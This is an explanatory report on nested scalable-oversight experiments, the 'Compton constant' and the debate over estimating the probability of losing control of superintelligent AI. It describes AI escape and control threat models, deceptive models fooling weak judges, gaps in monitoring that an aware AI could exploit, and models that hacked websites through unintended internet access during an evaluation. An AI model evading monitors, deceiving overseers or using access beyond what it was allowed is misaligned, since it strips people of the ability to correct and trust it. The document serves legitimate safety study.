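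The Elo formula helps explain why Wargames has the lowest success rate even though the Guard improves faster than Houdini. A single step of oversight can't succeed more often than the best chain of steps, so its chance of success is at most 9.4%. This means that the final Houdini leads the first Guard by at least 390 points at Wargames. Part of this lead comes from Houdini's 400 extra points of general ability. Unless each of those points adds almost a full point of skill, the rest must come from the game itself, which would then favour Houdini when both players are only as able as the weaker Guards. This fits the researchers' advice to look for forms of oversight that favour the Guard from the start and in which it also improves faster.

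Backdoor Code behaves differently because Houdini starts behind but improves faster. Two steps are best only within a limited range of gaps, which Engels and colleagues call a "Goldilocks zone". Beyond that range, a single step is better because, with the extra step, the Guard would be more able but Houdini would have gained even more.

They also consider what happens if people have to repeat the whole process. If a chain fails with probability p, people run a new one after every interval τ, and any failure is permanent, the probability of still having control after time t is

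P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

This probability falls to one half after τ × ln(½)/ln(1 − p). With one chain a year and a 10% risk of failure each time, that takes 6.6 years, or 69 years if the risk is 1%. Running a chain only every second year would double either figure. Engels and colleagues suggest that p could come from measurements in more realistic games, and it would then be an estimate of the Compton constant.

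### Debate with newer models and human judges

The closest experiments of 2026 used newer models and different tasks. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. Unlike the debaters in the 2025 study, the proposer and critic don't have to defend assigned positions.

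The critic helped in three of five pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over its score with the proposer alone. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The critic added 14 points even in a pairing with a very wide gap in ability, where the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5% of the logic problems by itself and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%.

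Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's own ability at the task did not predict where debate would help. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. If they are right, a single Elo score for each side leaves out something important, because a stronger model can also give more useful criticism. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first statement.

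All the Guards in the 2025 study were AI models, although any real chain of oversight would have to start with people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), which compares human and AI deception, points out that scores from games between models rank them only against one another, so chatbot ratings can't show how well people would perform as Guards.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments in which they asked a total of 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which might be defending either answer, did not help. In groups whose members voted, with confident votes counting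 for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges had mixed results with the same debates. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This broadly fits the 2025 finding that more able judges do better, though the pattern was not perfectly regular. The human result is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is low for the first step of a process in which every step has to succeed.

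### Do wider gaps always make oversight harder?

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that AI judges did worse than random guessing when they rated deceptive models five to 20 times their size. This supports the main worry behind the 2025 study and suggests that Debate's floor of about 50% does not apply to every way of using a judge.

But the same experiments also found a method that worked better as the gap grew. Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping a weak model, called the expert, to predict what other models will answer. If A is the answer under examination and B is another model's answer, the reward is

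ln P(B given A) − ln P(B)

Suppose the expert assigns a 20% probability to another model giving a certain answer, then raises it to 60% after reading A. If the other model did give that answer, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. The reward can be calculated without knowing which answer is true. Qiu and colleagues found that the method still distinguished honest from deceptive models when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. They also used an expert with 135 million parameters to retrain a model with 8 billion, which restored most of the truthfulness the larger model had lost through malicious training.

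They prove that honest answers are the best collective strategy under certain assumptions, including a shared starting view of how likely different answers are. They can relax that assumption when the group of models is large and varied. Relying on the method would still be risky if all the models came from the same company and had learned the same mistake, because their false answers would then predict one another very well.

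Overseers can also check a model's internal activity for signs of lying. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simple detector that flags answers that may be lies. Flagged answers go to a simulated expert reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap one that prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The model then trains on the reviewers' choices. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of answers contained undetected deception after training for a model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion.

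This trend is the opposite of what a fixed Guard would face against stronger Houdinis, because the detector gets its information from the model it watches and so can improve as that model grows. In *Did you lie?*, four kinds of detector were also all more accurate on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. But Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a detector trained on one kind of data could flag far too many honest answers on another. People might struggle to collect the right examples of deception from a superintelligence before they need the detector.

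Catching a lie may also not be enough to protect a weaker model. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), AI models negotiated over a used car with a failing transmission. The seller knew about the fault and was instructed to hide it. A small monitoring model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but the weaker buyers often could not turn a warning into a fair counter-offer, and some still accepted a bad deal.

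## Does the study support a 90% risk of losing control?

The 2025 study doesn't support a 90% risk of losing control. Its main results are for a gap of 400 Elo points between the overseer and the AI it oversees, and the highest failure rate they imply is 90.6%, in one simple game between language models. Turning that rate into the probability that people will lose control of a real superintelligence would require several untested assumptions. Tegmark puts the risk above 90%, but that estimate is his own and not a claim made in his paper.

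### Where the figure came from

Engels and colleagues do not estimate the Compton constant, which they define as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They call their four games simplified settings, and suggest that researchers could estimate the constant by applying the same method to more realistic ones, such as the procedures companies use to train their models.

On 10 May 2025, The Guardian reported that Tegmark had done calculations like Compton's and "had found a 90% probability" of an existential threat from highly advanced AI. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and the article doesn't describe the calculation or mention the games. Where it quotes Tegmark directly, he only urges companies to calculate the risk themselves. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. "They have to calculate the percentage."

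Tegmark had publicly put his own estimate at more than 90% on 30 April, ten days earlier. People often state beliefs this way, with a lower limit and no upper one. The newspaper's version sounds more like a measurement. It also describes a different event, since an AI could pose an existential threat without escaping control, much as nuclear weapons do now.

PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats the 90% figure as the result of Tegmark's calculations. It ends with a joke that if anyone releases a superintelligence, people will at least know "the exact percentage chance" that it ends humanity.

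Earlier versions of the work don't support the figure either. In one, Engels and colleagues reported success rates between 9.8% and 51.4%, almost the same as the later 9.4% to 51.7%, and explicitly left open whether scalable oversight would work in the real world. Their summary on an internet forum has no 90% estimate, and neither does the abstract on the NeurIPS website, which includes only the success rates for the four games. The paper's acceptance by the conference is therefore not evidence for the 90% figure.

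### How the games could produce 90%

Subtracting each success rate from 100% gives a failure rate of 48.3% for Debate, 86.5% for Mafia, 90.0% for Backdoor Code and 90.6% for Wargames. The Wargames figure was 90.2% in the earlier version. If Tegmark's number came from the study, it probably came from the two games with the highest failure rates. The average of all four is 79%.

The subtraction corrects a slip in the paper. Engels and colleagues write that the win probability from their equation would be an estimate of the Compton constant. But that is the Guard's probability of winning, so taken literally, their statement implies that a better overseer would mean a higher risk of escape. They must mean one minus that probability.

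All of these rates are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, and they depend heavily on that choice. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one by definition. In a game that favours neither side and in which each point of general ability adds one point of skill, the Guard would fail 64% of the time at a gap of 100 points, 76% at 200, 90.9% at 400 and 99% at 800. Extra steps of oversight would not help in such a game.

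Anyone could therefore have predicted a failure rate of about 90% at a gap of 400 without an experiment. The experiments were still worth running, because they might have revealed a game in which the Guard did far better. Debate seemed to be such a game, although the Guard's success rate in it is hardly better than chance.

Nothing in the paper connects superintelligence with a lead of 400 points. Engels and colleagues write in their forum post that the chance of success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, though this can't be true of Debate, where the chance levels off near 50%. Someone who expects a gap of 1,000 points could use the same three games to argue for a risk of nearly 100%, and someone who expects a gap of 100 could argue for a much lower one.

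### What a real estimate would need

Suppose people lose control only if a superintelligence tries to escape and nothing stops it. Let *h* be the probability that it tries, *f* the probability that oversight then fails, and *s* the probability that every other safeguard fails as well. Then

P(loss of control) = h × f × s

The games provide evidence only about *f*. Even with the Wargames failure rate of 90.6%, the risk reaches 90% only if *h* × *s* is at least 99.3%, which requires near certainty that the AI will try to escape and that no other safeguard will stop it. If *h* and *s* are both 50%, the risk is 23%. A much wider gap might raise *f* to 99%, but *h* × *s* would still have to be at least 91%.

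**Whether the AI is hostile.** Houdini always tries to win because the researchers told it to. Assuming that every superintelligence would act like Houdini sets *h* to 100%, which can only raise the estimate. Engels and colleagues left out one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it refused to play Wargames, so the results come only from models that didn't refuse. However, a refusal to play an escaping AI is weak evidence of what a model would do with a real opportunity.

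In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Tegmark argued that it is extremely difficult to ensure that an AI stays aligned while it repeatedly improves itself. He noted that talented researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on the problem for years without solving it. This is a good reason not to assume that *h* is small, but it doesn't show that *h* is close to 100%, since an AI might stay aligned even though nobody can guarantee it.

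The formula also leaves out ways of losing control that involve no escape, such as gradually handing economic and political power to AI, and this makes the estimate too low.

**Other safeguards.** In most of the games, Houdini only has to beat a single Guard to win. A real company could also restrict the AI's access to the internet, run several different monitors and shut off its chips. Ignoring these measures sets *s* to 100%, which again raises the estimate. The size of the increase depends on whether the safeguards would fail together. An AI that can deceive its monitor may use the same lie on the people who control the off switch, in which case *s* would be high however many safeguards there were.

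The size of the gap in capability between a new model and the best model people trust could raise or lower the estimate. People have some control over it, because they can stop before they train a model far more capable than the trusted one.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps in a chain assumes that the steps are independent. The estimate can be too high or too low, depending on how often the failures coincide. A worse possibility is that an AI deliberately behaves well at one step so that people will trust it to oversee the next. The later steps would then have a disloyal Guard, and the success rates from the games would not apply.

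Relying on role-play to predict how AI systems would behave could make the study's risk estimate too high or too low. Engels and colleagues note that the faults hidden in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans, so a human reviewer might have caught many that got past the AI Guards. But real attackers can spread a fault across several files, which makes it harder to find. In Debate, advanced AI systems might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes. The researchers also warned in the earlier version of the paper that a model instructed to deceive may be less capable of it than a truly hostile one.

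Wargames has the highest failure rate and is also the furthest from reality. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma. She is a persona from a chatbot website, and the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept adding her to the story. Gemini also decided whether the AI had escaped. Manipulating a stock character is probably easier than manipulating a real engineer, which would make the failure rate too high. The researchers told the narrator to be stricter, but their results hardly changed.

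A reader of the forum post asked whether the results were limited by the judging model's resistance to deception. In Debate, the judge is the Guard, so that resistance is what the researchers wanted to measure. Such a limit would be more of a problem in Wargames, where the narrator is supposed to be neutral.

### How long control would last

Engels and colleagues use the term Compton constant in two ways. They first use it for the probability that a superintelligence will escape human control, with no time limit. Later they use it for the risk that one attempt at nested oversight will fail, though people may have to make many attempts. If each attempt has a 10% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 22 attempts is about 90%. Two people who put the risk at 10% and 90% may therefore agree, if the first means a single attempt and the second means all 22.

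The control half-life is the number of attempts after which the chance of still having control has fallen to one half. It equals ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of failure in each attempt.

| Risk per attempt | Half-life in attempts |
|---|---|
| 3 in a million (the limit Compton reportedly set) | about 231,000 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 10% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 0.3 |

If each attempt carries a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of still having control is 53% after six attempts and 48% after seven. At a 90% risk, the half-life of 0.3 attempts has no practical meaning, because attempts only come in whole numbers. The chance of still having control would be 10% after one attempt and 1% after two.

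Converting attempts into years requires deciding what counts as an attempt. If a company makes one every three months, each with a 10% risk, the half-life is about 20 months. If five companies do the same, it is about four months. Engels and colleagues therefore stress that wise policy and system design might make attempts much less frequent, which would help even if the risk of each one stayed the same.

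The calculation treats *p* as constant. In practice, overseers might learn from each success, or each new AI might be harder to oversee than the last. The earlier version of the paper left out the logarithm in the denominator of this formula, so every half-life came out negative. The October 2025 version corrects the mistake.

### What other experts estimate

Engels and colleagues cited several older opinions as evidence that experts disagree about the risk of losing control. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had put the risk at 10–20% in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considered loss of control the default outcome, as Alan Turing had. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, considered the risk negligible.

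The disagreement was just as wide in September 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate of the risk of catastrophe as 10–25%, Hinton's as 10–20%, Elon Musk's as about 20% and Yampolskiy's as 99.99%. LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks such a disaster "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In 2024 he put the risk below 0.01%.

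Hinton has given two quite different numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%. That was his personal impression, while his estimate of 10–20% also takes into account that other well-informed people are less worried. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

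According to Axios, some of these people are estimating the risk of human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a range of 5–50% in October 2026, depending on the definition. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said in September that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, said in October that the risk was 50% if somebody creates superintelligence. Unlike Irving's estimate, Hubinger's includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence within the decade, so the two may be closer than they look.

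The Compton constant is narrower than most of these estimates, which makes it easier to discuss but no easier to measure. It is the probability of one outcome from one kind of AI, assuming that the AI exists.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. They made the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), nine months before the oversight study came out. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

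Forecasters can estimate a probability in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents involving comparable drivers. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, because nothing like it has happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory that people have good reason to trust. The third is to use personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

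They cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly stories about what a superintelligence might do, with no quantitative model.

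A forecaster's past record doesn't help much either, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would hugely exaggerate a risk of one in a million. Yet under the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. Because this argument concerns very small probabilities, it is a stronger objection to an estimate of 1% than to one of 90%. But nobody can check a 90% estimate of losing control against a record of similar events either.

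Tegmark's proposal is partly an answer to this kind of criticism, because he wants companies to replace personal judgement with measurement and theory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can work for a catastrophe nobody has seen. Astronomers estimate the risk from giant asteroids by counting thousands of small impacts and working out how their frequency falls as their energy rises. The oversight study similarly measures how often Guards fail at small gaps and extends the trend to larger ones.

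The extrapolation is weak because nobody knows whether a superintelligence would follow a trend that researchers fitted to chatbots, whereas large asteroids obey the same physics as small ones. The trend was already uncertain at a gap of 400, which is wider than any they tested.

In one reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that explicit probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for questions answered within a few years, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but not for loss of control itself. Still, someone who has repeatedly misjudged AI progress probably deserves less trust on that question too.

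In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast's host, Liron Shapira, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. In the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something given their evidence, so it can apply to an event that has never happened. Shapira is right that such probabilities are meaningful. But Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask whether a government may impose burdensome rules on people who don't share the belief, and they think it owes those people an explanation they can examine.

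A rough model with stated assumptions at least lets a pessimist and an optimist find out which of *h*, *f* and *s* they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds, which they can't do with a bare 90%. The danger is that a guess gains authority because it looks like a calculation, as it did in the coverage of Tegmark's 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor call this pseudo-quantification.

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that it is small enough to ignore. Tegmark relies on this when he asks developers for a risk bound, an upper limit on the danger. In the same LessWrong comment, he wrote that people insist on such bounds for aeroplanes and nuclear reactors, so it would be "crazy" to launch AGI without them. This argument doesn't depend on the 90% figure, because a developer who can't show that the risk is below some agreed limit would fail Tegmark's test whether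 the true risk was 90% or 2%.

Engels and colleagues fitted trends to typical results, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than their estimate. The physicists who checked whether nitrogen could ignite instead assumed the worst wherever they were unsure, so if their physics was right, the danger was no greater than they calculated.

Still, a regulator may only need to know whether the risk exceeds a limit, such as one in 10,000, the figure that US regulators use for core damage at a nuclear reactor in a year. With the lowest failure rate of the four games, 48.3%, and only a 1% chance that the AI tries to escape and a 10% chance that all other safeguards fail, the risk is about one in 2,000, nearly five times the limit. But if the chance that the AI tries to escape is 0.1%, the risk falls to about one in 20,000 and the AI passes. The decision would then depend on evidence about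 the AI's goals, which the four games were not designed to provide.

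## Do companies and regulators now calculate the probability of losing control?

As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have published a calculated probability of losing control of a superintelligence, and neither US nor EU law appears to require one. Developers publish test results and written arguments instead. Anthropic, which has published some of the most detailed arguments, rates the risk from its current models as "low" but gives no number.

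### What Tegmark asks of developers

Tegmark demanded a percentage for political as well as technical reasons. He told The Guardian in 2025 that if several companies calculated the Compton constant and reached a consensus, this would create the "political will" for global safety rules. A company that published a high figure would be acting against its commercial interest, so governments would have reason to take the figure seriously. But agreement would be weaker evidence if every company used the same method. If they all relied on the four oversight games, they would probably get similar answers and make the same mistakes.

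In his 2023 talk, Tegmark proposed that AGI without "quantitative safety bounds" should be illegal. He compared such AGI to a drug sold with no bound on the percentage of patients who will suffer side effects. As in drug approval, the developer would bear the burden of proof.

Drug companies calculate the risk of side effects by counting the patients who have them in trials. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial develops liver failure, the company can be 95% confident that the drug causes it in fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Developers can't measure the risk of losing control of a superintelligence this way, because they would have to release thousands of them and count how many escaped. US regulators also have no single limit for side effects, and they accept far more harm from a cancer drug than from a headache pill. The comparison with drugs is therefore a better argument for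 making developers show safety first than for setting a fixed numerical limit.

Regulators also approve drugs just before sale, and a check at that stage may be too late for AI. Anthropic has an internal model, known only as Model 2, that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rule about sales would not cover it, even though an unreleased AI could escape from the company that built it. Tegmark's proposal avoids this gap because it would outlaw the AGI itself.

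### How aviation and nuclear power get their numbers

Engels and colleagues cite two US limits, and the one for aircraft is one death per 100,000 flight hours. Regulators can check that limit by counting deaths. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year would exceed it if there were more than 100 deaths that year.

Engineers can't measure the rate of very rare failures by counting them. Under US guidance for airliners, a fault that would cause a catastrophe should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 114,000 years of continuous flight. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers estimate the rate by combining the failure rates of parts that they have tested or that have already flown on other aircraft.

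Nuclear engineers do the same. Suppose a reactor loses grid power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses all power once in 200,000 years (1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100). But if one in ten generator failures has a cause, such as a flood, that also disables the other generator, the reactor loses all power about once in 20,000 years. Engineers add up many such sequences to estimate the total risk of core damage, and compare it with the limit of one in 10,000 per year.

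These calculations can also be wrong. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the risk of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel concluded in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The study had identified small leaks and operator errors as important dangers, and both contributed to the accident, so its analysis of how accidents could happen was more useful than its overall estimate of the risk.

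AI developers have no past catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of losing control. They also can't estimate it from tests of individual parts, because nobody knows which parts of a neural network would have to fail for people to lose control.

### What the AI Safety Index asks for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, regularly publishes grades for AI developers in its *AI Safety Index*. For the latest edition (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

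Existential safety was the weakest category. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

The index advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and asks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. This is less than Tegmark wants. A company could follow the advice by setting a limit on a model's score in a hacking test, which measures the model's abilities, without calculating how likely people are to lose control of it.

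The grades are averages of expert judgement, so Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is less precise than it looks. The experts relied largely on public information, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey.

Developers do publish some measurements. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can measure how often a model misbehaves under particular conditions. To calculate the probability of losing control, OpenAI would also need to know how often those conditions arise and whether anyone would stop the model in time.

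### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* of August 2026, after several cybersecurity incidents.

The August rating has a formula behind it, which a post on LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains. Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown severe kind that affects a model's behaviour widely, and an unknown severe kind that appears only in certain situations. For each kind,

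expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm not prevented

Anthropic then adds the three results together. But it fills in the formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, widespread | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, only in certain situations | Low (chance and harm combined) | | Low |

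Two readers could accept this table and still infer very different risks. The middle row is an example, assuming that this kind of misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless somebody prevented it. A reader who takes "very low" to mean one in 1,000 and "somewhat low" to mean 40% would calculate a risk of one in 2,500, four times the nuclear limit. A reader who takes them to mean one in 100,000 and 10% would calculate one in a million, a hundredth of the limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and leans towards "medium" in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

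Replacing the words with numbers would still leave the problem that the terms depend on one another. Many of them rely on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If that claim is false, severe misalignment is more likely to have gone unnoticed, and people are less likely to prevent the harm.

### METR's verdict

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

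Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's monitoring illustrates the difference between a calculation and a judgement. According to Mowshowitz, one of the company's monitors checks a random quarter of the potentially consequential actions that models take through the most common coding tools. If a model attempted sabotage through ten such actions, the monitor would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of checking at least one of them, but it might not recognise the sabotage. Anthropic also concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. If the AI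 acted only in those gaps, the 94% figure would not apply.

There is evidence that Anthropic can miss serious problems. Mowshowitz writes that models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

A judgement like METR's can be based partly on such evidence even though nobody knows how to put it into a formula. It also comes with a reason, from which a regulator can work out when the judgement will no longer hold. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, it may not stay low as they improve. A regulator couldn't learn that from a bare figure of, say, 0.1%. But METR's verdict leaves unclear whether "low" means one in 100 or one in 100,000, and how much new evidence would change it.

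Anthropic's report estimates the expected harm from models that existed on 15 July 2026, none of which was a superintelligence. The Compton constant is the probability that a superintelligence escapes control, so even an exact number from Anthropic would not measure it.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to Tegmark's demand. Developers that sign its Code of Practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of several large-scale risks, including loss of control. But the code lets them express the estimate in words or numbers, so a rating like Anthropic's could be acceptable.

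California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but sets no limit on how likely one may be.

The main bill in Congress is the Frontier Act. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill by Anthropic as a variation on it. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would have to interpret that standard, and the government would bear the burden of proof, whereas in drug approval the manufacturer bears it. No pending bill is known to require developers to calculate the probability of losing control.

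### Would a number be better?

Numerical estimates would let regulators combine risks across the industry, which they can't do with descriptions like "low." If ten companies each take an independent 1% risk of losing control, each might honestly call its own risk low, but the chance that at least one of them loses control is almost 10%.

Publishing numbers would also make it harder for companies to change a rating quietly. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had called a risk "very low" in February but "low" in its August report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support one of its February ratings, that the risk from AI automating research was very low. If Anthropic had published a percentage, outsiders could have seen how large the correction was.

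False precision is just as real a danger, as one of Anthropic's thresholds illustrates. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if AI doubles the pace of AI progress by doing the research. The AI Safety Index recommends quantitative thresholds of this kind. Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed this one by July, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had. Nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to settle the matter.

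Outsiders may not be able to check the figures either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A company that needed a risk estimate below some limit to launch a product would have a strong incentive to choose favourable assumptions, and regulators would need to see the evidence to notice this.

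Present evidence suggests that regulators would learn more by asking for numbers where developers can measure something, such as how often a monitor misses sabotage that testers planted. For everything else, developers could give a range and explain their reasoning. A regulator could still refuse permission if the top of the range was too high, which would give developers a reason to narrow it.

Some researchers are trying to develop the missing theory. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, on estimating the probability of catastrophic failure from a model's internal workings. Suppose a model fails only when two independent internal conditions occur together, and each occurs on one input in 10,000. The model then fails on one input in 100 million. A tester might never see a failure, but a researcher who understood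 the mechanism could measure how often each condition occurs and multiply the two rates.

Winer presents this as a hoped-for method, and researchers still lack much of the mathematics it requires. They would also need to describe the inputs the model will receive, which is difficult if people are trying to make it fail.
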